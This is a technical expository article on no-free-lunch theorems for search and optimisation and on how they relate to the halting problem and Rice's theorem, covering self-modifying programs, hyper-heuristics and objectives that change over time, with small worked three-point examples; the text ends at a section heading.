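# No-free-lunch limits for self-modifying algorithms and changing objectives, and the role of the halting problem

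## Background: the no-free-lunch theorem and the halting problem

The no-free-lunch theorem is a result in the theory of search and optimisation. It concerns search algorithms, which look for a good solution by trying candidates one after another and noting the value of each. According to the theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so none does better than trying candidates at random. A method that plans delivery routes well must therefore do poorly on other problems, most of which never arise in practice.

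In the no-free-lunch theorem, every algorithm is a fixed rule, and in the basic version the problem stays the same while the algorithm works on it. But a self-modifying program can change its own instructions, including those that choose later changes. The world or the agent itself can also change an agent's goal while the agent is working. This raises the question of whether an agent that rewrites itself, or whose goal changes, can beat a limit that applies to every fixed algorithm.

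The halting problem is the best-known example of a different kind of limit, which comes from the theory of computation. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Whether this prevents programs from checking their own rewrites, or makes self-improvement impossible in general, depends on the exact content of the halting theorem, which is quite different from that of the no-free-lunch theorem.

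### The setting

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) starts from a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of values. An objective function f, often called a cost function, gives each candidate in X a value in Y. There are |Y|^|X| such functions, a finite number but a huge one in any practical case. Assuming finite sets excludes little in practice, since a digital computer stores even a "real number" as 32 or 64 bits.

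The algorithm can learn about f only through an oracle, a black box that takes a candidate and returns its value. The algorithm's history is the ordered list of candidates queried so far and their values. A search algorithm is a rule that maps each history to the next candidate to query. Hill climbing, simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms all fit this definition. Branch and bound, a method that discards whole groups of candidates after inspecting partial solutions, does not fit because it uses information that the oracle doesn't provide.

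Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, although many practical algorithms keep no record of the points they have visited and query some of them again. If repeats counted, the theorem's equality between algorithms would fail. Suppose that X has three points, that Y contains only 0 and 1, and that an algorithm uses its first three queries on the same point. It finds a 1 on four of the eight possible functions, while any algorithm that visits all three points finds one on seven. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), a paper on realistic search algorithms, states more generally that revisiting points breaks a condition the theorem needs. Whitley (2004), in *New Insights about No Free Lunch*, notes that algorithms which focus their search are especially prone to repeats, so they perform worse than plain enumeration when repeats are counted.

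The other convention is to ignore computing time. Performance depends only on the sequence of values the algorithm has seen. An algorithm that computes for a year between queries scores the same as one that picks its next point instantly, provided both see the same sequence. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude measures such as wall-clock time from the scope of their results.

### The theorem and its smallest useful case

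Write v for a sequence of m values, and P(v | f, m, a) for the probability that algorithm a sees exactly that sequence in its first m queries on f. If the algorithm and the function involve no randomness, this probability is 0 or 1. Theorem 1 of Wolpert and Macready is that for any two algorithms a and b, and for every v,

Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over all objective functions. In other words, the sum does not depend on the algorithm. It follows that any performance measure computed from the values alone has the same average for a and for b. The lowest value found so far is such a measure, and so is the number of queries before the best value turns up. Hill climbing and hill descending therefore tie on average, even when the aim is to find a maximum.

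There are eight functions from X = {1, 2, 3} to Y = {0, 1}. Suppose the aim is to find a point where the function's value is 1. Algorithm A always queries the points in the order 1, 2, 3. Algorithm B starts at point 2 and adapts its order to the value there. If the value is 1, it queries point 3 and then point 1. If the value is 0, it queries point 1 and then point 3.

| f(1) f(2) f(3) | Values A sees | A's first 1 | Values B sees | B's first 1 |
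|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | never | 0 0 0 | never |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | query 3 | 0 0 1 | query 3 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | query 2 | 1 0 0 | query 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | query 2 | 1 1 0 | query 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | query 1 | 0 1 0 | query 2 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | query 1 | 0 1 1 | query 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | query 1 | 1 0 1 | query 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | query 1 | 1 1 1 | query 1 |

Each algorithm finds its first 1 on the first query for four functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for the remaining function. Any other fixed order or adaptive rule gives the same counts.

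The columns of values show why. Across the eight functions, each algorithm produces each of the eight possible value sequences exactly once, because anyone who knows the algorithm can recover the function from the values. The first query is fixed, so the first value gives f at a known point. That value determines the second query, so the second value gives f at another known point, and so on until f is known everywhere. Two different functions therefore never produce the same full sequence, and since there are eight functions and eight sequences, each sequence comes from exactly one function. A different algorithm matches functions to sequences differently, but the collection of sequences is the same, so an average over the collection is the same for both algorithms.

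The same argument works for any finite X and Y. There are |Y|^|X| functions and equally many full value sequences. If the algorithm stops after m queries, each sequence of m values comes from exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions, one for every way to fill in the unseen points. This number is the sum in Theorem 1.

Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, reaches the same result using an adversary. No function exists in advance. Each time the algorithm queries a new point, an adversary inside the black box draws a value at random and records it. The values do not depend on which points the algorithm chooses, so no choice of points can improve them. By the end the adversary has defined a complete function, and every function was equally likely. Randomized algorithms gain nothing either, and Wolpert and Macready confirm that their own proof covers such algorithms.

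Culberson also uses the adversary to show how severe the limit is. Of the functions that give every n-bit string a different value, every algorithm finds the best string within k queries on the same fraction, k/2^n. With 20-bit strings and a thousand queries, that is about one function in a thousand.

Equal averages don't mean that every algorithm wins as often as it loses, though people often describe the theorem that way. That description is true only if each win is weighted by its size, as Wolpert (2020) does in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* In the three-point case, the order 2, 3, 1 finds a 1 sooner than the order 1, 2, 3 on three functions, each time by one query. The order 1, 2, 3 finds a 1 sooner on only two functions, by two queries on the function whose only 1 is at point 1 and by one query on the other. Each order's wins total three queries, but 2, 3, 1 wins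 more often, while 1, 2, 3 never loses by more than one query. Wolpert and Macready call this kind of asymmetry a head-to-head minimax distinction, and the theorem allows it.

### When the equality holds

The uniform average over all functions is a strong assumption, and much of the later work is about how far it can be weakened. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition under which the theorem holds for a uniform average over a smaller set of functions. All search algorithms have equal average performance over the set, on every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that relabelling the candidate solutions of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set.

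In the three-point case, relabelling moves the 1s but doesn't change how many there are. The eight functions therefore fall into four blocks: one function with no 1s, three with one, three with two, and one with three. A set is closed exactly when it consists of whole blocks. The three functions with a single 1 form a closed set, and on them every algorithm needs two queries on average to find the 1. This agrees with a formula in Igel and Toussaint's *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (2004). When n of the |X| points are good, any algorithm needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) queries to find the first good one.

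Removing the function with its 1 at point 2 leaves 001 and 100. The set is no longer closed, because swapping points 2 and 3 turns 001 into the missing function, 010. On average, the order 1, 3, 2 needs one and a half queries to find the 1, the order 1, 2, 3 needs two, and algorithm B needs two and a half. In the literature, a free lunch is a difference in average performance over a stated distribution of problems.

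The equality can hold even when some functions are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint proved that it holds for a probability distribution over functions if and only if any two functions that take each value the same number of times have the same probability, which means that permuting X leaves the distribution unchanged. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, call such a distribution block uniform. A block contains all the functions that take each value the same number of times, and different blocks can have different total probabilities. For example, suppose each of the three points holds a 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The distribution is then far from uniform, since the function 000 has probability 0.729 and the function 111 has probability 0.001. But every algorithm finds its first 1 at query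 one with probability 0.1, at query two with probability 0.09 and at query three with probability 0.081.

Sufficiency is the easy half of the proof, because each block is closed and its functions have equal probabilities. To prove necessity, Igel and Toussaint suppose that f and a relabelled copy g have different probabilities. They take one algorithm that visits the points in a set order and another that visits them in the correspondingly relabelled order, so the second gets the same sequence of values on g as the first gets on f. A performance measure that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to all others then has average p(f) for the first algorithm and p(g) for the second.

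Nobody would choose that performance measure in practice. When a set of functions breaks the condition, there is a free lunch on some measure, but it may not be a measure anyone cares about. For example, the functions 011 and 110 do not form a closed set, because 101 is missing. If the measure is the best value seen in two queries, every algorithm scores 1 on both functions, since each has only one 0. The algorithms do differ in how soon they see the first 1, and starting at point 2 is best on that measure. Everitt and colleagues note that, for a single fixed measure, all algorithms can perform equally even on some sets that are not closed.

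Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, restates the condition in terms of learning. The equality holds if and only if, after any history, every unseen point has the same probability of holding any given value. The observations may be informative, as long as they don't favour one unseen point over another. With the three functions that have a single 1, for example, once the algorithm has found the 1, the remaining values must be 0, but this doesn't help it choose where to look next. Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof for the special case in which the values at different points are independent and share one distribution. The next value then has that same distribution whichever new point the algorithm picks. The slides treat this independence as equivalent to closure under permutation,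 but the single-1 functions form a closed set whose values are not independent, so independence is the narrower condition.

The exact condition almost never holds for a set of functions chosen at random. Igel and Toussaint count the closed sets, and their formula gives 15 of the 255 non-empty sets in the three-point case, 31 of 65,535 with four points, and 2,047 out of more than 10^308 with ten. This count proves little about the problems people actually have, which are not random sets. Their better argument is that real search spaces have neighbourhoods. If, for instance, no highest point may be right next to a lowest point, the set of allowed functions is no longer closed, because some relabelling will put the two side by side. Streeter gives an example from genetic algorithms, where candidates are strings of genes. Under the no-free-lunch condition, two candidates that share 98 per cent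 of their genes are no more likely to have similar values than two that share 2 per cent.

The condition therefore fails for most problems of interest. Streeter says that anyone who rejects the assumption has grounds to ignore the result. Wolpert disagrees. He regards the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, not a claim about the world. Knowing that real problems are not uniform is not enough to determine which algorithm to use.

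Wolpert argues from a formula for the probability that an algorithm sees a given value sequence v, which is the sum, over all functions f, of p(f) times P(v | f, m, a). Here p(f) describes the world and P(v | f, m, a) describes the algorithm, and performance depends on how well the two match. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities, have presumably produced algorithms that match the instances researchers care about. Knowing only that p is not uniform does not provide such a match. Wolpert supports this with a theorem that averages over all distributions p instead of over the functions. It shows that an algorithm that does better than another on some set of distributions does correspondingly worse on the rest.

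Streeter and Wolpert are both right in the three-point case. If someone knows that the 1 is never at point 2, the order 1, 3, 2 is better than the order 1, 2, 3, and no theorem rules this out. The orders are therefore no longer equal once the excluded point is known, as Streeter says. If someone knows only that one of the three points is excluded, each with equal probability, then all three single-1 functions are equally likely again and every order needs two queries on average. Only knowing which point is excluded helps the search, as Wolpert says. This leaves open where a program that improves itself could get such knowledge.

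The basic theorem assumes that X and Y are finite and that f does not change. Wolpert and Macready also treat objectives that change over time, and others have studied how much of the theorem holds when X is infinite. Each extension needs its own conditions.

### Programs that stop and programs that do not

The no-free-lunch theorem treats an algorithm as a rule, in effect a finite table with an entry for every history. A program, as the term is used here, is a finite text of instructions that takes a finite text as input and, if it ever stops, leaves a finite text as output. The choice of programming language does not matter much. Church's thesis, which Culberson compares to a law of physics, is that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape for memory, can carry out anything that any realistic computer can. Nobody can prove the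 thesis, but all the sufficiently powerful models of computation so far have turned out to be equivalent.

A total program halts with an output on every input, while a partial program may run forever on some inputs. A search algorithm in the sense of Wolpert and Macready is total by definition, because it assigns a next point to every history that leaves some points unseen. A program that a person or another program has just written may not be total, and could loop forever even on the first history.

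The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program halts on that input. A program that decides this must always stop and give the right answer. The proof that no such program exists goes back to Alan Turing, and its modern form is a few lines long.

Suppose a total program H solves the halting problem. Given a program p and an input x, H outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever. We can then use H to write a program D that takes a program p as input and runs H on (p, p) to check whether p halts on its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever. If H outputs "no", D halts. If D halts on its own text, then H outputs "yes" for (D, D), so D loops forever. If D does not halt on its own text, then H outputs "no", so D halts. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

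For each candidate H, the proof constructs one pair on which that H fails, but not a pair on which every program fails. For any single program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so either the program that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is correct, though we may not know which. If a program halts, running it long enough will confirm this, but no method can confirm in every case that a program never halts. Whether p halts on x within a million steps is decidable, because we can run p for that many steps and check.

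### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of many undecidable questions about programs. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. What a program computes is the output it gives for each input on which it halts. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

Suppose a program Z could decide whether any given program outputs 0 on every input. For any program p and input x, we can write a program q that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then outputs 0. If p halts on x, q outputs 0 on every input; otherwise, q never outputs anything. Running Z on q would therefore determine whether p halts on x, for every p and x, which is impossible. The general proof works the same way, with some other behaviour in place of "outputs 0".

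The theorem concerns a program's behaviour, not its text, so a program can decide whether another program is longer than a thousand characters or contains a certain instruction. The theorem also concerns *arbitrary* programs. If all the programs in question are known to halt on every input, one can find out what any of them outputs on a given input by running it. Within a restricted class of programs, even the halting question can be easy, because programs without loops, jumps or recursion always stop.

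### Three kinds of claim

Results about what no agent can do take several logical forms, and arguments about self-modifying agents tend to go wrong by switching between them. The three forms that matter here differ mainly in what they quantify over.

An averaging result concerns a set of weighted problems that is fixed before any algorithm is chosen. It establishes either that all algorithms have the same average performance over that set or that their averages obey some bound. The standard example is the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that any two algorithms have the same average but does not determine how well either performs on a particular problem. An algorithm could therefore do very well on every problem its users will ever face, as long as it does badly on others.

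A diagonal result shows that for each computable agent there is a problem on which it fails, and that someone who knows the agent can build that problem. A similar construction works in the three-point case. Given any search rule, we can find the point it queries last when every answer is 0, and put the only 1 there. The order 1, 2, 3 finds the 1 in the function 001 only on its last query, while the order 3, 2, 1 finds it on the first query but does as badly as possible on 100. Because each problem is built for a particular agent, a diagonal result gives no reason to think that all agents are equally good. One agent may beat another on average, or on every problem in some list that matters, even though each has a problem that defeats it.

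An undecidability result concerns a yes-or-no question about programs in an infinite collection. It shows that every proposed decision procedure answers wrongly, or never answers, for at least one program in the collection. The result may not hold for a smaller collection. Undecidability results are closely related to diagonal results, since the proof for the halting problem uses a diagonal construction. For any proposed decision procedure H, the proof builds a program D on which H fails. But a diagonal result shows that an agent performs badly at a task, whereas an undecidability result shows that no general method exists for answering a question about programs.

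Neither undecidability nor equal averages across algorithms implies the other. On the three-point problem, different algorithms have equal averages, but running a total search program on all eight functions answers any question about what it does there.

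## Whether the theorem covers a program that rewrites its own code

The theorem covers a program that rewrites its own code, provided the program meets the conditions that apply to every search algorithm. The theorem compares fixed rules, and a rule, in Wolpert and Macready's sense, is only a map from histories to next queries. A program can follow a single such map while its code changes at every step, even if none of the original code remains after a hundred queries.

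### The reduction to a fixed map

Let h(t) be the history after t queries, and let c(t) be the program's code at that moment, including any data it has stored.

1. The current code c(t) and the history h(t) determine the next query.
2. The current code and the history, including the value just observed, determine the next code, c(t+1).
3. Every history contains all the earlier ones. So if the starting code c(0) and the history determine the code at one step, they also determine it at the next. By induction they determine it at every step.
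4. The starting code and the history therefore determine every query. Since the starting code is the same whatever the objective function is, the next query depends on the history alone.

This makes the whole system one map from histories to queries, which is all that the theorem means by an algorithm.

The argument needs only a machine with a fixed way of executing whatever code it currently holds. It therefore still applies when the program can change the instructions that choose later changes, even though no update rule in the program is then permanent. If the program can also rewrite its own interpreter, the interpreter counts as part of the code, and the processor executes that code.

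The induction follows from the definition of a search algorithm, but Wolpert and Macready do not state it for self-modifying programs. The closest published step is in Wolpert's 2020 chapter, which imagines a scientist who tests a fixed set of learning algorithms on the data and uses whichever does best. Wolpert points out that this scientist is "simply a rule" from data to predictions, and so counts as one learning algorithm. Unlike the scientist's algorithms, a self-modifying program's possible later versions are not listed in advance, but the starting code and the history still determine which version comes next.

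The eight functions on three points illustrate the reduction. Suppose a program queries point 1. If the value is 1, it keeps its code and queries points 2 and 3 in order. If the value is 0, it rewrites itself to query point 3 before point 2. It finds its first 1 on the first query for four functions, on the second for two (001 and 011), on the third for one (010), and never for 000. Every fixed order gives the same counts of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Compared with the order 1, 2, 3, the self-rewriting program needs one fewer query on 001 and one more on 010.

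The theorem also covers a program that rewrites itself at random. If the program tosses a coin whenever it considers a change, all the tosses could be made beforehand and written on a list. Given the list, the program is deterministic, so it has the same average as every other algorithm. This is true for every possible list, so it is also true for the randomized program, as long as the tosses are independent of the objective function. If the program above makes its rewrite only on heads, it needs two and a half queries on average for both 001 and 010, while a fixed order needs two for one and three for the other, which gives the same average. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) includes a random mechanism in its definition of an algorithm.

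### Repeats, computing time and access to the objective

The theorem's conditions on the set of problems are the same whether or not a program modifies itself. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, restates them for algorithms that differ only in the order in which they evaluate points. The theorem also makes assumptions about the program and its access to the problem, and a program that rewrites its own code could violate these.

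A rewrite might erase the list of points already visited, so that the program queries some of them again. *Beyond No Free Lunch* treats each repeat as a query to an extra point that must have the same value as the original. This removes the repeats, but the set of functions on the enlarged space is not closed under permutation, because relabelling the points can give an original and its copy different values. If repeats count as queries, they can lower the program's average score over all functions but never raise it, at least on measures where seeing more values never lowers the score. A program that repeats ten of its hundred queries has the results of only ninety.

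The same paper also proves that, for any distribution of problems, a randomly chosen enumeration, which visits every point once, does at least as well on average as a randomly chosen algorithm that repeats queries. This result doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's introduction that random enumeration has the best expected performance of all search algorithms on any problem set. If 001 is the only function in the set, a program that starts at point 3 finds the 1 immediately, however often it repeats queries afterwards.

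A program can become faster by rewriting its own code, but the theorem does not measure computing time. If the new version picks the same queries in a thousandth of the time, it gets the same score, though it may save its users a great deal of money. Wolpert and Macready leave computing time to computational complexity theory, which they regard as complementary to their own analysis.

The objective must also be a black box. If a program can read the table of values for f, its next query can depend on values at points it has not yet queried. In the three-point case, such a program finds a 1 on its first query for all seven functions that have one. An oracle that took longer to answer when a neighbouring point had a high value would leak information and have a similar effect. In both cases the advantage comes from the extra information, and a fixed program with the same access could do equally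 well.

Wolpert observes that people often know the function f explicitly and still treat it as a black box, as when they run the same algorithm on every instance of the travelling salesman problem. Wolpert and Macready also note that someone can have a complete description of a function without knowing where its best point is.

### Programs that hang

Self-modifying programs are especially likely to break the condition that a search algorithm always returns a next query, since a bad rewrite can send the program into an endless loop.

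A program could query point 1 and, if the value is 0, rewrite itself into an endless loop. It would find a 1 only on the four functions whose value at point 1 is 1. Every algorithm that does not hang finds a 1 on seven of the eight functions. So the equality fails for programs that can hang, and in this example hanging makes the program perform worse.

We can also deduce that hanging never raises a program's average over all functions, on any measure that extra observations can't worsen. For any program that sometimes hangs, there is a second algorithm that makes the same queries but, where the program would hang, queries the remaining unseen points in numerical order. On every function, the second algorithm observes everything the program does, and perhaps more. Because it always returns a query, it has the same average as every other algorithm that never hangs, so the program's average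 is the same or lower. This holds even if nobody knows where the program hangs, because the theorem covers every map from histories to queries, including maps that nobody knows how to write down.

The restriction on measures matters because a measure that penalised every query could favour a program that hangs early, just as it would favour one that stops on purpose. Further queries cannot worsen the best value found so far or the chance of having found a 1, so neither of these measures favours a program that hangs early.

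In practice, a timeout restores the missing condition. A supervising routine allows, say, a million instructions for each choice of query, and picks a default point if the program has not chosen one by then. The program that loops after a 0 then goes on to points 2 and 3, and finds a 1 on seven functions. The timeout also cuts off some computations that would have finished. This changes which functions the program does well on, but not its average over all of them. The program must not be able to rewrite the supervising routine, because it could then remove the timeout.

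A supervisor should also watch for repeated queries. If only distinct queries count, a program that queries point 1 forever never makes a second query that counts, so it has effectively hung even though it keeps producing output.

Without a supervisor, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary self-modifying program always returns a query. This is true even in the three-point case, where a program must return a query for at most seven histories: the empty history, two after the first query and four after the second. The program's computation on any of these histories could run without limit.

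Under the no-free-lunch theorem, if a program always returns a new query and the other conditions hold, its average performance equals the common average. This holds for self-modifying programs too, even though nobody can always check whether they meet the conditions. A conditional statement can be true even when its condition can't be checked in every case. For example, a theorem about prime numbers applies to a very large prime even if nobody has yet found out that the number is prime. If a self-modifying program sometimes hangs, its average is no higher than the common one on the measures just described. We therefore don't need to know whether the program ever hangs to conclude that it cannot beat the common average.

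The no-free-lunch theorem is easy to confuse with the undecidability of the halting problem. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) reasonably warns against reading the no-free-lunch theorem as a claim that no algorithm is best for everything, but wrongly adds that such a claim would restate the halting problem. The claim can be proved without undecidability. On the functions 100, 010 and 001, an algorithm that was best on every function would have to find the 1 on its first query each time. Its first query is the same point in all three cases, so no such algorithm exists.

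### Choosing between versions by their record

Many designs for self-improvement keep several versions of a program and continue with whichever has done best so far. By the reduction, the complete system has the same average performance over all functions as any other algorithm. Wolpert and Macready also prove a separate result that holds for a single objective function.

Wolpert and Macready run two algorithms on the same function for the same number of queries. A "choosing procedure" then uses both sets of results to select which algorithm to continue with. A "rational" procedure keeps the one that has found the better value, and an "irrational" procedure keeps the other. They hold the function and both sets of results fixed, and average over all pairs of algorithms that would have produced those results. The values found afterwards have the same distribution under every choosing procedure.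 The result also holds when they weight each set of results by its probability.

A case with four points shows why. Suppose one algorithm has queried point 1 and found a 1, and the other has queried point 2 and found a 0, so only points 3 and 4 are new. Half of all algorithms that start at point 1 query point 3 before point 4, and so do half of those that start at point 2. Keeping the successful algorithm therefore brings no advantage on average. An algorithm here is an arbitrary table of responses, and the entries it has already used carry no information about the rest.

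In a real program, unlike an arbitrary table, the same few lines of code usually produce both the early queries and the late ones, so past behaviour is some guide to future behaviour. Wolpert and Macready's conclusion allows for this, since they hold that justifying a choosing procedure requires assumptions not only about the objective function but also about how the algorithms are related to the function and to each other. In 1997 they did not know which collections of algorithms would favour the rational procedure. They cite a related result in supervised learning, the task of predicting values from labelled examples, which suggests that the irrational procedure may often do better among algorithms well matched to the problem.

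Wolpert later made the same argument about cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. Cross-validation holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one with the lowest error on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the highest error. Each is a fixed rule from data to predictions, so by the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, the two perform equally well on average over all target functions.

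Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation. He concedes that it is hard to produce functions on which it wins, or to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. In his view, confidence in cross-validation rests on an assumption about which problems occur in the world, and nobody has yet managed to write that assumption down. A program that keeps the rewrites with the best test results relies on the same assumption, which may well be a good one but doesn't come from the rewriting.

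Algorithm selection systems try to pick the best available solver for each problem. In the survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), Kotthoff accepts that the theorems would apply to these systems too, so that gains on some problems bring losses on others. Most of the systems in the survey still improve performance across a range of problems. These findings are compatible because researchers test the systems on problems of practical interest, which are far from a uniform sample of all functions.

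### Learning from earlier problems

Woodward (2010), in *The Necessity of meta bias in search algorithms*, reaches a conclusion close to the reduction by a different argument. He describes the bias of a search algorithm as a probability distribution over the search space. A randomized algorithm may give a different answer on each run, but its average behaviour over many runs stays the same. He therefore calls the bias static, even for algorithms with a self-adaptive component. An algorithm does badly if its bias does not match the class of problems, so Woodward argues that an algorithm intended for many instances needs a meta level that shifts the bias of the base level. In slides from 2014, he explains that the base level learns about the function, while the meta level learns about the distribution of functions.

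The meta level is part of the program, so the reduction applies again. Together, the two levels form one fixed map from everything observed on all problems so far to the next query. But unlike a program facing a single problem, such a program has information from earlier problems, which partly answers where a self-improving program could get knowledge that helps it search.

Take again the case in which one of the three points, chosen at random with equal probability, never holds the 1. Suppose the program faces a series of such problems in which the excluded point stays the same and the 1 is equally likely to be at either of the other two each time. The first problem takes two queries on average, in any order. On the second, a program that rewrites itself to start where it last found the 1 needs 1.75 on average, because the 1 is at that point again with probability one half and at each of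 the other two with probability one quarter. Once the program has found the 1 at two different points, it can query those two first and needs 1.5 on average.

The same rewrite does harm if the 1 is never at the same point twice in a row and is equally likely to be at either of the other two. Starting at the last successful point then takes 2.5 queries on average, while leaving that point until last takes 1.5. If each problem is independent of the earlier ones, with the 1 equally likely to be at any of the three points, neither rewrite changes the average. Learning from earlier problems helps when later problems resemble them in the way the program's starting code was written for.

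*The Search for a Search* states the general limit in terms of "active information", which measures in bits how far a search improves on random sampling. If random sampling succeeds with probability p per query and an assisted search with probability q, the active information is log₂(q/p). Raising the probability of finding one particular 16-bit string from 1/2^16 to 16/2^16 per query takes four bits. If a search for a search method starts with no active information, the methods it finds do no better, on average, than random sampling. Adding levels, such as a search for a search for a search, doesn't help.

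Montañez (2013), in *Bounding the Number of Favorable Functions in Stochastic Search*, bounds the number of problems that can suit a given algorithm. His definition lets the algorithm choose a new probability distribution over queries after every observation, so it covers random rewrites. Each problem is a set of target points in the search space. He proves that, for spaces of at least 19 points and b of at least 2, at most a fraction 2^−b of all target sets can give the algorithm b or more bits of active information.

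The bound is correct, but it reflects how rare small target sets are and hardly measures how well a program's rewrites match its problems. The proof counts the target sets small enough for a gain of b bits to be possible at all. A typical set contains about half the space, so random sampling already finds a target about half the time and no method can gain much more than one bit. With 20 points, only about 2 per cent of sets are small enough to allow a gain of two bits, even for an algorithm that is told where the targets are. The bound for that gain is 25 per cent.

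### When searching over search methods gives a free lunch

A hyper-heuristic is a search algorithm whose candidates are themselves search methods or problem solvers. Poli and Graff (2009), in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists*, prove that "in some practical situations" there is a free lunch for such algorithms. This seems to contradict the claim that further levels of search bring no gain on average, but whether it does depends on what counts as a query.

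The no-free-lunch theorem holds exactly when the set of possible functions is closed under permutation, and this condition can fail at the higher level, allowing a free lunch. In the three-point case, let the candidates be the six orders in which a solver can query the points, and score each order by the number of queries it needs to find a single 1. Wherever the 1 is, two orders score 1, two score 2 and two score 3. These scores could be assigned to the six orders in 90 ways, but only three of them can occur, one for each position of the 1. The set of possible score functions is therefore not closed under permutation, even though the set of underlying functions is.

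A hyper-heuristic can exploit this by first trying the order 1, 2, 3, because the score shows where the 1 is. For example, if the score is 3, the 1 is at point 3, and any order that starts there is best. This method needs 5/3 tries on average to find a best order. A hyper-heuristic that ignores the scores and tries the orders in the sequence 123, 132, 213, 231, 312, 321 needs an average of three. If all 90 assignments were possible and equally likely, every hyper-heuristic would need an average of 7/3.

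This free lunch exists only if each test of a solver counts the same, however many points the solver queries. By the time the hyper-heuristic has scored the order 1, 2, 3, the search in that order has already found the 1. If we count queries to the underlying function instead, the hyper-heuristic and its solvers together form one search algorithm, which averages two queries over the three functions, like any other. So the free lunch at the higher level does not conflict with the equality at the lower one. It is useful in practice when someone can reuse the chosen solver on later problems, which must share some structure with the first.

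Searching over programs adds a complication because many programs compute the same function. In his thesis, Woodward argues that this breaks the assumptions of the no-free-lunch theorems, since some functions have more programs than others. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and recombination, searches a space of this kind. In *Free lunches for function and program induction*, Poli, Graff and McPhee (2009) find free lunches there for a variety of practical problems, but only in the sense that not all such algorithms are equally good on every performance measure.

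Stronger results are possible for a single problem with known structure. LeadingOnes is a standard test function that counts the 1s before the first 0 in a string of bits. *Simple Hyper-heuristics Optimise LEADINGONES in the Best Runtime Achievable* (Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker, 2018) proves that simple rules for switching between local search heuristics can solve it as fast as any method built from those heuristics.

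## Objectives that change from outside

So far, the search program could change but the objective function stayed fixed. Wolpert and Macready also prove a theorem for objective functions that change between queries. These changes come from outside, so the algorithm's queries don't affect them.

### The theorem for changing objectives

The search begins with an initial function f₁. Before each later query, a map T turns the current function into a new one, so f₂ = T₁(f₁), f₃ = T₂(f₂), and so on. The map can differ from step to step, but it must be a bijection on the set F of all objective functions, so two different functions never turn into the same one. The three-point case has eight functions, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible bijections at each step.

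When the function keeps changing, a queried point's value can change too, so Wolpert and Macready consider two scoring schemes. Scheme 1 gives each point the value it had when the algorithm queried it. This suits a trader who resells every purchase immediately and so cares about the price at that moment. Scheme 2 gives each point its value under the latest function, which suits a collector who keeps everything and cares about what the whole collection is worth today.

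Theorem 2 is that for any two algorithms a and b, any initial function f₁ and any number of queries m greater than one,

Σ_T P(v | f₁, T, m, a) = Σ_T P(v | f₁, T, m, b),

where v is the sequence of values under either scheme, without the first value. The sum runs over every possible choice of bijections, while f₁ stays fixed. The theorem leaves out the first value because no map has acted yet when the algorithm makes its first query. If f₁ is 001, an algorithm that starts at point 3 sees a 1 and an algorithm that starts at point 1 sees a 0, whatever T is. Averaging over f₁ as well would bring the first value back into the theorem.

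The proof counts the bijections that send f₁ to a given function g. There are exactly (|F| − 1)! of them, because the other functions can be mapped to the remaining ones in any order. In the three-point case this is 5,040 for each of the eight possible g. Averaging over T₁ therefore makes f₂ equally likely to be any function. The same count applies to T₂, whatever f₂ was, and to every later map. So averaging over all T amounts to drawing a new function uniformly at random before every query after the first.

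The proof for scheme 2 is short. The algorithm chose its points before it could learn anything about the latest function, so the function's values at those points are random draws from Y. Scheme 1 needs a longer proof because each value comes from a different function. Wolpert and Macready remove the last function from the sum, then the last query, which leaves the same expression with one fewer query. They repeat this until only the first query is left.

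A self-modifying program gains nothing here either, since its starting code and the history still determine each query. Its past observations are also less useful than in the static theorem, where a 1 found at point 2 stays there. Here, averaging over all T makes point 2 as likely to hold a 0 as a 1 at the next query.

### What the bijection premise rules out

Wolpert and Macready require bijections because other maps could narrow the possible functions to a set that favors some algorithms. For example, suppose the map sends every function to 001. From the second query on, an algorithm that queries point 3 finds a 1, while one that queries point 1 does not. A set that contains only 001 is not closed under permutation, so it fails the condition for equal averages in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A bijection cannot cause this narrowing, because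 if all eight functions are equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after any bijection.

The counting argument requires only that equally many maps lead from any given function to each function in F. The collection of all maps on F, bijective or not, also has this property. In the three-point case there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 such maps, and 2,097,152 of them send a given function to any chosen one. Maps that send several functions to 001 are balanced by maps that send several to each of the other functions, so the theorem still holds. The premise that the maps are bijective matters when the average covers only some maps, for instance those that favour 001 and 100.

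### Dynamics that stay the same

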